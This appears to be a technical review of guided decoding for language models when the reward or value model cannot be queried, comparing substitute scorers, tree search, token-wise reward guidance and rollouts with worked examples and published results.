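# Guided decoding when the reward or value model cannot be queried: the substitutes and what they cost

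## What guided decoding scores, and when the scorer is unavailable

Guided decoding is a family of methods for steering a language model, called the base model, while it writes, without changing its weights. The base model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it takes in the prefix, which is the prompt plus the response so far, and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The decoding software draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats the process. Guided decoding adds a second model that scores text for a property the user cares about, such as politeness or a correct answer. The software then shifts the probabilities towards tokens likely to lead to a better score.

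Guided decoding suits cases where retraining costs too much, or where different users want different behaviour from one model. Unlike fine-tuning, it needs the scorer for every response, for as long as the system is in use. Quite often the scorer is unavailable, for example because its developers have deleted it or because it needs an answer key that exists only for test questions. The decoder then has to use a substitute, and the practical question is how much quality is lost.

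Scorers differ in the input they take. A reward model scores a finished response. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes the usual design as a transformer with a small output layer that returns a single number. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which people marked the one they preferred. Wu also counts a compiler that runs tests on generated code, or a rule that checks a final answer, as a reward model. A value model takes a prefix and predicts the reward that the finished response will get. It can be far smaller than the base model. In *Q♯*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a 1-billion-parameter value model to steer a 70-billion-parameter language model.

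Reward models and value models are easy to confuse because both take in text and return a number. *Don't throw away your value model!* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the task is to continue a gloomy sentence in a positive tone. The sentence begins "You can't fix one dangerous situation with one ...", and the language model's most likely next word is "bad". A sentiment classifier, serving as the reward model, could grade the completed sentence well enough, but to choose the next word the decoder needs a value model's forecast of how the sentence will turn out with "bad" and with "person".

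Best-of-n sampling is the simplest way to use a reward model, and it needs no forecasts. The base model writes n finished responses, and the one with the highest score is kept. This works with any scorer that can read finished text, but the base model has to produce a good response by luck. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) analyses a toy task in which the base model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and a response earns its reward only if it contains no c. At a length of 20 letters, the chance of success is (2/3)^20, or about one response in 3,300, so best-of-100 nearly always fails. A decoder with a correct value for every prefix never writes a c, so it succeeds on its first attempt.

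### The target distribution and the soft value

It might seem that the decoder should simply look for the text with the highest reward. *The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (2026) separates that search from the aim of matching a distribution, and points out that an unconstrained search can end up on unnatural text that the base model would hardly ever write, and that happens to score well. The standard remedy is a KL penalty, a charge for departing from the base model. KL divergence measures the departure: take the responses that the guided system writes, compute for each the logarithm of its probability under guidance divided by its probability under the base model, and average. The result is zero when the two distributions coincide. Guidance then aims to maximise

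average reward − β × KL divergence from the base model,

where β is the weight of the charge. A smaller β makes departures cheaper and the guidance stronger. Zhou and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it limits reward hacking, in which a system collects high scores with bad text, and it limits the loss of abilities that the base model already had.

This objective has exactly one solution, and the derivation takes a few lines, which *EXACT* (2026) sets out. Write p(y) for the base model's probability of a finished response y, r(y) for its reward, and q(y) for the probability under guidance. Differentiate the objective with respect to q(y), with a multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one, and set the result to zero:

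r(y) − β (log(q(y)/p(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Solving for q(y) gives p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) times a factor that is the same for every response. That factor has to be whatever makes the probabilities sum to one, so

q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

with Z the sum of p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all responses. This is the target distribution. The objective is strictly concave, so no other distribution does as well.

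How far the target moves from the base model depends on the probabilities the base model assigns. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a political prompt with two possible responses, a left-leaning one with base probability 0.9 and a neutral one with 0.1. The user values the left-leaning response at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With β = 1, the target gives the neutral response a probability of only 0.23, even though the reward model matches the user's preferences perfectly.

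The formula for q concerns whole responses, while a decoder has to choose single tokens. The quantity that connects the two is the soft value of a prefix s:

v(s) = β × log E[exp(r/β)],

where the expectation runs over the ways in which the base model might complete s. For a finished response there is nothing left to complete, and the soft value is just the reward. The decoding rule is to multiply the base probability of each candidate token by exp(v/β), where v is the soft value of the prefix with that token added, and then to rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.

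This reaches the target exactly, and Rohatgi and colleagues include the proof. Add up the target probabilities of all responses that begin with a given prefix s. The sum comes to p(s) × exp(v(s)/β) / Z, because the soft value already averages exp(r/β) over the completions. The target's probability for a next token a is the sum for the longer prefix (s with a added) divided by the sum for s, which is

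p(a given s) × exp(v(s with a)/β) / exp(v(s)/β).

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 accounts for it. Multiplying these factors along a whole response cancels every intermediate soft value, because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The result is p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

For example, in one decoding step with β = 1, tokens A and B might have base probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and soft values of 0 and 1.

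- A keeps a weight of 0.7 × exp(0) = 0.7.
- B gets a weight of 0.3 × exp(1) = 0.815.
- The weights sum to 1.515, so the probability of B rises from 0.30 to 0.54.

If a surrogate gives B a value of 0.5 instead of 1, B's weight becomes 0.3 × exp(0.5) = 0.495, and its probability reaches only 0.41. The same scoring error has a larger effect under stronger guidance. Halving β to 0.5 raises B's probability to 0.76 with the correct value but only to 0.54 with the surrogate's, so the error lowers it by 0.22 instead of 0.12. An equal error for A and B would not change the probabilities, because the common factor cancels in the rescaling and only the differences between candidates' values affect each step.

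The soft value can differ from the average reward. Suppose one token leads to a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability, and another always leads to a reward of 1. Both average 1, but with β = 1 the first token's soft value is log((1 + e²)/2) = 1.43, while the second's is 1. If the base model gives the two tokens equal probability, the target gives the first 0.61 and the second 0.39. Zhou and colleagues criticise two earlier guidance methods because both use the plain average, and so may not reach the target even with perfect value models. The difference between the soft value and the average shrinks as β grows.

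All of this requires the soft value, and computing it exactly means averaging over every possible completion of every prefix, which Rohatgi and colleagues describe as typically intractable. Practitioners instead let the base model complete many prefixes, record the reward each time, and train a value model to predict the outcome. They need the reward model for this training, but not during generation. A reward model alone is not enough to guide generation token by token because, as *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, the token-level target requires the soft value at every prefix, and a reward at the end of the text does not supply it.

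### What can be missing, and why

Some value models exist during training but are unavailable afterward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), for years the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for tuning language models against a reward, trains a value model alongside the language model to estimate which tokens helped. Liu and colleagues pointed out that developers then deploy the tuned language model without saving or releasing the value model's checkpoint, and urged them to stop doing this.

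In *Putting the Value Back in RL*, Sareen, Moss and colleagues (2025) observe that the algorithms now popular for training reasoning models never build a value model. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. This avoids training a second network that is slow, uses a lot of memory and is often inaccurate, but it leaves no value model to guide decoding afterwards. When Sareen and colleagues used data already produced by the reinforcement learning to train the language model to verify its own answers, accuracy on mathematics problems with parallel sampling rose by more than 20% compared with the same training without the verifier.

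The final reward can be unavailable during decoding for several reasons. In two of the four tasks that Liu and colleagues study, steering sentiment and reducing toxicity, the reward model also measures success at the end. A decoder that could query this model could search for text that it scores highly, even mistakenly, and the final score would mean little. The researchers therefore kept the reward model out of generation, and their search method, PPO-MCTS, uses the value model's score for the finished text instead. In a third task, the language model writes background knowledge to help another model answer a question, and the reward depends on the correct answer, which is not available when a real user asks. Human judgement is also impractical to use during decoding, because generation would have to wait for a rater between tokens.

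Guided decoding can also need too many scorer calls, or too much computation, to be practical. In their toxicity experiments, Liu and colleagues run 20 simulated look-aheads per token, generate up to 20 tokens, and sample 25 continuations per prompt. If each look-ahead called a remote scorer, one prompt would need up to 10,000 requests. Their reward came from Perspective API, an online toxicity-rating service run by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service and offers no help with migration. A scorer on the user's own hardware can still be too slow. *FastGuide* (2026), which deals with diffusion language models (these fill in masked positions over several passes instead of writing from left to right), reports that step-by-step guidance takes 3.5 to 4.4 times as long at inference as unguided best-of-n.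 Each verifier added to an ensemble requires more computation.

A scorer may also give poor guidance, even when it is available, fast and free to use, because it was trained only on finished text. Reward models and off-the-shelf classifiers are usually trained this way. They still return a score for half a sentence, so the user gets no warning that the score is a guess about a kind of input missing from the training data.

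PPO applies a KL penalty to each token, relative to a reference model that is usually the language model before reinforcement learning. Reproducing the scores a PPO-tuned model was trained on therefore also requires that earlier model, the final value of the KL coefficient β, and any constants used to rescale the rewards. Liu and colleagues note that some implementations adjust β during training and that its final value is often lost. Others rescale rewards separately for each training batch, by factors that are unknown at inference time. The KL term can be dropped, but they warn that this raises the risk of reward hacking. If the base model has not been tuned this way, the problem does not arise, because the base model is its own reference.

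| What is missing | Why the decoder cannot consult it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a prefix | Developers discarded or never released the checkpoint | PPO value models, according to Liu and colleagues |
| Value of a prefix | The training algorithm never builds a value model | GRPO and similar methods, according to Sareen and colleagues |
| Value of a prefix | The available scorer learned only from finished text | Most reward models and off-the-shelf classifiers |
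| Final reward | The reward is also the grader and has to stay out of generation | Sentiment steering and toxicity reduction |
| Final reward | Scoring needs a gold answer or a human | Background knowledge for question answering |
| Final reward or value of a prefix | Calls are too slow or too remote to make at every token | Perspective API, which closes after 2026 |
| Reference model behind the KL term | The earlier model, the final β or the scaling constants are gone | PPO with an adaptive β or batch-wise rescaling |

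The user has different resources in each of these situations. If the reward model is merely slow, the user can run it thousands of times in advance and train a faster predictor, but if the value model has been deleted and there is no reward model, only the language models are left to work from.

### Two kinds of error, and how much a surrogate recovers

A surrogate's scores can differ from those the original scorer would have returned, which is a substitution error. The original scorer can also differ from what people want, which is a proxy error, and a perfectly faithful surrogate reproduces that error in full. Wang and colleagues treat even the learned reward model as a stand-in for the user's actual utility.

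Liu and colleagues' human evaluation shows a fairly clear proxy error. When they steered text towards negative sentiment, tree search raised the success rate from 65% to 91% by the automatic measure. Crowdworkers who compared the outputs in pairs also tended to find the searched text more negative, choosing it in 47% of comparisons and the plain samples in 29%. But they found it less relevant to the prompt (30% against 50%) and less fluent (34% against 44%), although it had scored slightly better on the automatic fluency measure. The reward did not include relevance, so a better copy of the sentiment classifier would not have prevented the loss of relevance.

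A common yardstick for substitutes is the recovered gain:

recovered gain = (quality with the surrogate − unguided quality) / (quality with the original scorer − unguided quality).

A value of 1 means that the substitution lost none of the gain, 0 means that the surrogate did no better than unguided decoding, and a negative value means that it made the text worse. The number means little without knowing how the full gain is measured. In the one-step example above, if quality is the probability of token B, the surrogate recovers 0.48 of the gain. If quality is the penalised objective, the scores are 0.300 unguided, 0.385 with the surrogate and 0.416 with the correct value. The recovered gain is then 0.73, because the surrogate stays closer to the unguided model and so incurs a smaller KL penalty.

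The recovered gain also means little if one of the two scorers grades the results. Suppose the true quality of responses is normally distributed, and the original scorer and the surrogate both measure it with independent, normally distributed errors whose spread equals that of the quality itself. Best-of-n with either scorer raises true quality by the same amount, so the true recovered gain is 1. However, the measured gain is 0.5 if the original scorer grades the results and 2 if the surrogate does. This is because selecting the highest scores favours responses whose scores are too high, and grading with the same scorer counts those errors as quality. The grade therefore has to come from a measure that neither scorer optimised, such as human comparison or a separately trained judge. *FastGuide* reports a separate quality score next to the reward for this reason.

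Published results often fall short of that standard. In the sentiment experiments, again using Liu and colleagues' figures, 52.4% of plain samples had the desired positive tone. Best-of-n raised this to 72.2% when the reward model chose among the candidates, but it was 51.5% when the value model chose, a recovered gain of −0.05. Recovering none of the gain is a poor result on any scale, but the exact fraction is unreliable because the reward model also defined success, which biases the comparison in its favour.

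Even with an impartial grader, recovered gain is unreliable when its denominator, the gain from guidance over the unguided baseline, is small. *FastGuide* reports that guiding one token at a time beat unguided best-of-n by 0.6 to 1.0 reward points, and that its faster method stayed within 0.75 points of token-by-token guidance. If best-of-n is the baseline and the faster method loses the full 0.75 points, the recovered gain is −0.25 if guidance was worth 0.6 points and +0.25 if it was worth 1.0. In another of the paper's comparisons, guidance was worth roughly 4 points, so the same loss would leave a recovered gain of about 0.81.

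The ratio can also be well above 1. In the political example from Wang and colleagues, the user's average utility is 1.1 without guidance and 1.23 when the reward model matches the user's true preferences. With an exaggerated reward model, which scores the two responses 0 and 3 instead of 1 and 2, utility rises to 1.69, so the recovered gain is about 4.5. With only two responses, tripling the difference between their scores has the same effect as cutting β to a third, so most of the apparent improvement comes from stronger guidance. A fair comparison keeps the KL divergence from the base model equal for both scorers and includes the original scorer's gain, in its own units, beside the ratio.

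## Using a value model for a missing reward, and the reverse

When either the reward model or the value model is missing, the quickest remedy is to use the other. The software still runs, because a value model will return a number for a finished response and a reward model will return one for an unfinished response. Liu and colleagues tried both swaps in PPO-MCTS, their tree-search method. The experiments are from 2023 and use small models, but they let readers compare the two swaps directly.

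### The tree search

PPO trains a policy, which is the language model, together with a value model. In each round, the policy writes responses and the reward model scores them. Each token also receives a KL penalty of β × log(p/p₀), where p is the policy's probability for the token and p₀ is the reference model's. The value model is trained with a squared-error loss to predict the return from each prefix, which is the final reward minus the penalties on the remaining tokens. PPO then raises the probability of tokens that led to a higher return than the value model predicted and lowers the probability of those that led to a lower one.

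PPO-MCTS keeps both models after training. The tuned policy becomes the base model, and the value model guides a Monte Carlo tree search through its possible continuations. Each node of the tree is a prefix, and each branch adds one token. Before choosing a token the software runs a fixed number of simulations, each in four stages:

1. Select. Starting from the current prefix, the software moves down the tree. At each node s it takes the token a with the largest value of Q(s, a) + c × p(a given s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s′)). Here Q(s, a) is the estimated return from adding a, s′ is the prefix that results, N counts visits, and c is a constant. The second term favours tokens that have a high base probability and few visits so far. The descent ends at an unexplored node.
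2. Expand. The base model computes next-token probabilities at that node, and the k most likely tokens become new branches.
3. Evaluate. The value model scores the node's prefix. If the text is already complete, the reward model supplies the score instead. Each new branch takes the node's score as its starting Q.
4. Back up. The software retraces its path to the root and updates each Q(s, a) to γ × V̄(s′) minus the KL charge for a. V̄(s′), the mean value, is a visit-weighted average of the estimates below s′, and γ is a discount factor. Visit counts along the path go up by one.

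After the last simulation, the software picks the next token according to the visit counts. A token collects many visits only if its continuations keep scoring well, so one bad forecast affects the choice less than it would if the value model judged each token only once. By Liu and colleagues' naive estimate, running S simulations per token makes decoding 2S times slower, or 100 times slower with the 50 simulations they ran in the sentiment task.

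The starting Q in the third stage is their own change. Standard tree search starts new branches at zero, but PPO returns can run into the tens, so the search would hardly ever visit an untried branch next to an explored one with a return that large. The best success rate they found for positive sentiment was 86.7% with the change and 79.7% without it.

### Replacing the final reward and the KL charge

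The search needs the reward model in the third stage and the reference model in the fourth. An appendix to the paper describes what to do without them.

If the reward model is unavailable, the value model's output on the finished text can be used instead. PPO sets no training target for this output, because no return is left to predict once the text is finished. The last target is for the prefix just before the final token, and it equals the reward minus one KL penalty. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the missing target but call the approximation reasonable, because many implementations start the value model as a copy of the reward model, whose output on finished text is the reward. It is hard to say how closely the output still matches the reward after PPO, since the updates that improve predictions for prefixes also change the output on finished text.

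A user may need to substitute the value model even when the reward model is available, because some implementations normalise the reward during training by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation. If nobody recorded those two constants, the raw reward and the value model's forecasts are on different scales, so the search cannot average them. *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search* (2021) used values at finished nodes before PPO-MCTS did, so that tree search could optimise for quality metrics that are unavailable during decoding.

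The search also replaces Q with the mean value V̄(s′) when the reference model is missing, because it cannot compute the KL penalty. It does the same when β is unknown, or when batch-wise rescaling leaves the value model's predictions in unknown units. Some versions of PPO also set negative penalties to zero, and a user who does not know whether this happened cannot reproduce the penalty either.

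For example, suppose β = 0.15, γ = 1, and two tokens lead to mean values of 1.0 and 0.9. The base model gives the first token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.1, so its penalty is 0.15 × log 6 = 0.27 and its Q is 0.73. Both models give the second token the same probability, so its penalty is zero and its Q is 0.9. The full rule therefore ranks the second token higher, and using the mean value alone would reverse the order.

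Some of the KL penalty still applies, because the value model was trained to predict returns net of that penalty. Its score for a prefix therefore includes the predicted penalties for later tokens, and only the penalties for tokens inside the tree are left out. The selection rule also multiplies by the base model's probability, which keeps the search close to the tuned policy, though not to the reference model. Wang and colleagues prove that when rewards lie between 0 and B, the target's KL divergence from the base model is at most of order B/β. Without the penalty, β is zero and the bound no longer limits the divergence. In their experiments with guided decoding, capping the reward reduced reward hacking, so a cap may partly compensate for a lost penalty.

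Liu and colleagues trained their PPO models for the sentiment and toxicity tasks without batch-wise rescaling or adaptive β, so they could compute the KL penalty and used the value model to replace only the final reward. Their chatbot was trained with both features, so its search used mean values without the penalty.

### The measured cost

In the sentiment task, a PPO-tuned GPT-2-large continues negative prompts from web text in a positive tone, for at most 20 tokens.

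| Decoding method | Scorer | Positive continuations | Fluency measure (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | none | 52.44% | 3.57 |
| Best-of-n | value model | 51.47% | 3.56 |
| Best-of-n | reward model | 72.16% | 3.58 |
| Token by token, no tree | value model | 62.47% | 4.94 |
| Tree search | value model | 86.72% | 3.42 |
| Tree search | reward model in its place | 81.00% | 3.80 |

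The best-of-n rows isolate the value model's output on finished text, because nothing else affects which text is chosen. The value model's recovered gain is about −5%, but the denominator of that figure is doubtful. Liu and colleagues give n = 50 for the value model's row but no n for the reward model's. They do not name the classifier that graded the texts, but they call the reward "the final objective", so the same classifier probably both selected and graded them.

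If the reward model also did the grading, selecting with it fails only on prompts where every candidate fails. If each sample had an independent 52% chance of success, at least one of two candidates would succeed 77% of the time, and at least one of 50 would almost always succeed. A result of 72% therefore means that some prompts hardly ever get a positive continuation, that n was very small, or that another classifier did the grading. None of these explanations changes the result for the value model, whose choices were no better than random picks. For negative sentiment, it raised the success rate only from 65.28% to 65.62%. It did a little better on toxicity, where best-of-20 lowered the average maximum score from 0.1880 to 0.1782, but tree search with the same value model lowered it to 0.1241.

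Most of the tree search consists of scoring unfinished text, which the value model learned to do. This helps explain why the search did so well even though the value model cannot rank finished texts. It is unknown how replacing the final reward affects the search, because Liu and colleagues report no run that keeps the value model for prefixes and changes only the scorer for finished text. The true reward might have raised the 86.72% considerably or not at all. The effect also depends on how often the search reached the end of a text, which may have been seldom with a limit of 20 tokens.

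Replacing the reward with a value model is hardest to avoid in the question-answering task, where computing the reward requires the correct answer. Tree search raised average accuracy over five datasets from 58.69% to 59.11%, compared with 55.07% when the answering model received no generated knowledge. The replacement is therefore compatible with a small gain, though the same comparison is missing here.

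In the reverse swap, the reward model is the surrogate for the value model. The recovered gain is (81.00 − 52.44) / (86.72 − 52.44), or about 83%, with some loss of fluency. This figure probably overstates how well the swap works. The reward model was used for every score in the tree, including those for finished texts, where it is the right scorer, and it may well have been used to grade the results. Sentiment over 20 tokens is also an easy case, since a few words often settle the tone.

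The chatbot, a LLaMA-7B model writing up to 256 tokens, gives a worse result. The average reward was 1.7176 without guidance, 1.7532 with the value model and 1.7004 with the reward model in its place. The reward model therefore recovered −48% of the value model's gain. That percentage is unreliable because the full gain is only 0.036, but the search guided by the reward model still scored below plain sampling, even though the same reward model graded the responses. Longer responses could explain the greater loss, but the task, the models and the number of simulations also changed. The value model started as a copy of the reward model, so the two differ by 50 steps of PPO training.

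The tree search also improved the results. When the value model scored each candidate token once, with no look-ahead, the chatbot's average reward dropped to 0.8945. In the sentiment task, the same shortcut gave 62.47%, using the 10 most likely tokens. Tree search with 10 simulations and 10 branches reached between 67% and 84% at the same final sampling temperature, depending on the strength of the exploration setting.

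### Reward models that guide token by token

*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024), the best-known method for steering with a full-text reward model, works without tree search. It appends each of the k most likely next tokens to the prefix and scores the k results with the reward model. It then adds w times the reward to the base model's own score for each token, and either keeps the token with the highest total or samples in proportion to the exponentiated totals. The sampling version is the exact decoding rule with w = 1/β and the reward in place of the soft value.

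Any existing reward model can be used in place of a value model without further training. Each token requires k reward calls, but these can take little computation if the reward model is small. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, estimate that ten calls per token to a small reward model add 47% to the computation of a 7-billion-parameter base model, whereas best-of-10 adds 900%.

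Khanov and colleagues tested the method on requests from a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, with responses of up to 128 tokens. Average reward rose by 19.56% over greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. The same model guided and scored the responses, so this figure is biased upwards. GPT-4, a more independent judge, rated the guided response at least as good in 64.33% of 300 comparisons. Because ties count as successes, two identical systems would also score above 50%.

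The average reward rose and then fell as w increased. With exact soft values, the average reward under the target can only rise as guidance gets stronger, so the decline suggests that the prefix scores were faulty, and greedy selection may have made the problem worse. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a large w favours short-term rewards at the expense of the whole response.

Rashid and colleagues explain why the prefix scores shouldn't be expected to be right. Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses, by minimising −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where σ is the logistic function. This loss uses only finished responses, so two models that agree on all of those have the same loss however much they disagree on prefixes. Training therefore leaves the prefix scores undetermined. In the extreme, a reward model could return zero for every unfinished text and the correct reward at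 the end. It would rank finished responses perfectly for best-of-n, but a decoder guided by it would follow the base model unchanged until the last token. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) traces the errors of ARGS to the same mismatch between training on finished responses and scoring prefixes.

The argument shows what training permits, but actual networks may still generalise sensibly from whole texts to fragments. Experiments by Rashid and colleagues suggest that they partly do. The researchers compared ARGS with the same greedy rule guided by a reward model also trained on prefixes. They scored the outputs with a separate full-text reward model on the first three tasks and with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, on the fourth.

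| Task | Unguided | Full-text scorer (ARGS) | Scorer also trained on prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | −0.11 | 1.57 | 2.06 |
| Helpful and harmless dialogue | −1.42 | −0.97 | −0.97 |
| General instructions (UltraFeedback) | −0.18 | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| English–German translation (BLEU) | 31.7 | 29.4 | 33.2 |

The full-text scorer achieved about three quarters of the prefix-trained scorer's gain on summaries and about half on general instructions. The two did equally well in dialogue. ARGS fell below unguided decoding only in translation, by 2.3 BLEU points, which is less than the standard errors of about 3.5 points. The zero-until-the-end case therefore does not occur in practice, but the loss varies a great deal between tasks, and a user cannot infer it from the reward model's accuracy on finished text.

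*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) still uses the greedy version of ARGS as a baseline, with k = 25.

### Newer tests on partial responses

Several later papers measure how a reward model's score for part of a response relates to its score for the whole. *InCo-DPO* (2025) sampled five responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for each instruction in UltraFeedback, scored the first 100 tokens and the full text of each, and found a correlation of 0.81 between the two scores. Responses shorter than 100 tokens get the same score both times, which raises the correlation. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), with a different reward model and 50 dialogue prompts, found that the correlation rises steadily as the partial response includes more blocks.

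These correlations can overstate how useful partial scores are for decoding, which only compares candidates for the same prompt. Some prompts get higher scores than others whatever the response. If such differences made up 80% of the variance in both the partial and the final scores, the correlation would be 0.8 even if the partial score did not help predict which of two responses to the same prompt would score higher in the end.

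*From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) examines that narrower comparison by cutting the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt at the same point and scoring both fragments. The gap between the two scores is typically smaller for short prefixes, so guidance is weakest early in the response, when changing direction would still be easy. This may be due more to how the reward model was trained than to a lack of information in the prefixes. In *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025), reward models trained on responses cut to 40% or 50% of their length did about as well on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, as those trained on whole responses. Much of what people prefer is apparently visible in the first half, but a model trained only on whole responses may not detect it in a fragment.

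Correlation also ignores a shift that affects all scores alike, and reward models show such a shift. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which learn to score only at the end-of-text marker, tend to give lower scores the earlier in the text they are read out. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) had described the same pattern in a summarisation model, with negative values at most tokens before the marker.

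A reward model's scores can rise with position regardless of content, which harms PPO training when the value model starts as a copy of that model. PPO credits a token with the rise in predicted return that follows it, so early tokens get credit they don't deserve. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments with long mathematical reasoning, responses became shorter and accuracy fell. When they first trained the value model on responses from a fixed policy and also changed how it receives the final reward, the score on a mathematics competition rose from 5.6 to 49.0.

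The shift is less serious for guided decoding, because an error shared by candidates of equal length cancels when they are compared. It should still matter in the decision to stop and in tree search. A candidate that ends the response produces a finished text with a normal score, while every other candidate produces a fragment with a depressed score, so the comparison can favour ending too early. Tree search averages scores from different depths, so it may overrate branches merely because it has explored them further. This could have contributed to the poor chatbot result, though Liu and colleagues did not test for it.

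Checking whether each intermediate score equals the average final reward, given the text so far, is a better test than correlation. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) measures whether the scores are too high or too low on average, how far they miss, and whether the remaining error can be predicted from the score. The paper's reward model was trained for consistency over time, but one example shows why scores must also reflect what the base model is likely to write. When the prompt asks for the capital of Italy, a response that begins "It is" loses reward at first and regains it sharply at "Rome". If the base model nearly always writes "Rome" next, a value model would have counted most of that reward before the word appeared.

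## Scoring predicted completions and querying less often

A decoder can estimate the value of a prefix by having the base model finish the text and scoring the result with the reward model. Researchers call such a completion a rollout. For example, a reward model that scores "It is" inaccurately can still score "It is Rome" accurately once the base model has added the missing word. With rollouts, the reward model scores only finished text, the kind it was trained on, but the decoder needs many completions and discards nearly all of them.

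### What a rollout estimate costs

For each new token, the decoder appends each of the k most likely candidates to the prefix, has the base model finish each of these texts n times, and scores all k × n results. It then averages each candidate's n scores to estimate its expected reward, or applies the soft-value formula to them to estimate its soft value.

With ten candidates per token, one rollout per candidate and a 128-token response, this takes 1,280 reward calls. The base model also generates about 81,000 tokens that never reach the user, because every rollout runs to the end of the response. That is enough tokens for 635 complete responses, so guidance by rollouts is worth the computation only if it beats best-of-635.

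One rollout per candidate also gives a very noisy estimate. The standard error of an average falls with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many calls. If a candidate leads to a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, the standard error is 0.5 with one rollout, 0.25 with four and 0.125 with sixteen. The decoder compares candidates, and the difference between two such estimates is noisier than either one. For a true gap of 0.1 to equal two standard errors, the decoder would need 200 rollouts per candidate.

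Strong guidance makes the soft value even harder to estimate, because rare high rewards dominate the average of exp(r/β). Suppose one completion in 100 earns a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. With β = 0.1, the soft value is 0.54, but a sample of ten rollouts misses the good completion 90% of the time and gives an estimate of 0. If the sample includes it once, the estimate is 0.77. With β = 1, the soft value is only 0.017, so missing the good completion causes little error.

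At these prices, rollouts are easier to afford as one-time training labels for a value model.

### Completing the text with an aligned model

The base model's completions may underrate a token that only a better model would continue well. *Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduces Transfer Q⋆, which completes the text with a language model already tuned towards the reward. The tuning can use, for example, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The tuned model proposes ten next tokens and completes the text once from each. The reward model scores the ten results, and the decoder multiplies the tuned model's probability for each token by exp(score/β).

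This estimates a different quantity from the soft value. In the earlier example with β = 1, one token leads to a reward of 0 or 2 with equal probability and another always leads to 1. The base model's completions average 1 for both tokens. After the first token, a model tuned exactly to the target reaches the reward of 2 in 88% of its completions, which raises the average to 1.76. That token's soft value is 1.43, because it subtracts the KL penalty for steering the completion towards the better outcome.

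The method also starts from the tuned model's token probabilities, which already reflect the reward. In the example, the first token has a probability of 0.61 under both the target and the tuned model, and multiplying by the exponentiated averages raises it to 0.77. Transfer Q⋆ therefore guides more strongly than β implies. This may help if the reward influenced the tuned model too weakly, but a fair comparison would have to account for the difference.

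Chakraborty and colleagues instead measure success by how far the average reward falls short of the highest average any model could reach. They prove that this shortfall is at most β₀ × KL, where β₀ is the penalty weight used in tuning and KL is the divergence of the reward-maximising model from the base model. A second term, which depends on the decoding step, can only lower the bound. The guarantee is useful if the tuning penalty was weak or the base model was already close to the best one, but otherwise the bound can be too loose to be informative. For example, if a single response is best and the base model gives it a probability of exp(−50), the KL divergence is 50, and with β₀ = 0.1 the first term is 5, although the shortfall cannot exceed 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1. The proof also concerns the average over completions, while the algorithm scores only one.

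The available model was often tuned towards some other reward, r′, so it may favour completions that the intended model would be unlikely to write. The indirect version of Transfer Q⋆ corrects for this by weighting each completion's score by exp((r − r′)/β₀), divided by the average of that factor over completions. The correction is exact with unlimited samples, but it adds noise when the two rewards disagree. With β₀ = 0.1, a completion's weight is multiplied by 148 if r exceeds r′ by 0.5. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, the corrected version still earned a higher average reward than the uncorrected one, including when they artificially altered the reward model.

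In three direct-transfer experiments with models of about 7 billion parameters, GPT-4 rated the output of Transfer Q⋆ at least as good as the tuned model's in 70% to 77% of 300 comparisons, and at least as good as that of ARGS applied to the untuned model in 72% to 87%. The tuned model wrote one response per prompt while Transfer Q⋆ wrote ten completions per token, so some of its advantage over the tuned model may come from the extra computation.

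*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much weaker results for Transfer Q⋆ on two small models, with 100 responses per benchmark graded by a separate reward model. On harmful requests, Transfer Q⋆ improved on the unguided models, raising the score from −6.47 to −4.52 for Qwen3-1.7B and from −21.17 to −18.38 for Llama-3.2-1B. On general instructions it lowered both models' scores, and Qwen's fell from 1.81 to −2.94. ARGS, which scores the partial response without completing it, did slightly better than Transfer Q⋆ in three of the four cases and much worse in the fourth. Hu and colleagues attribute Transfer Q⋆'s weak results to the high variance of the completions. This is plausible with one rollout per candidate, though they were promoting a competing method.

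### One guess instead of many completions

Diffusion models can forecast their finished output with much less computation. An image diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, and at each step its network predicts the finished image from the noisy one. *Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest way to use this prediction, which is to score the predicted image and treat the score as the value of the noisy state. This takes one reward call per state and no training. A language model that writes from left to right has no comparable one-step prediction of its finished text.

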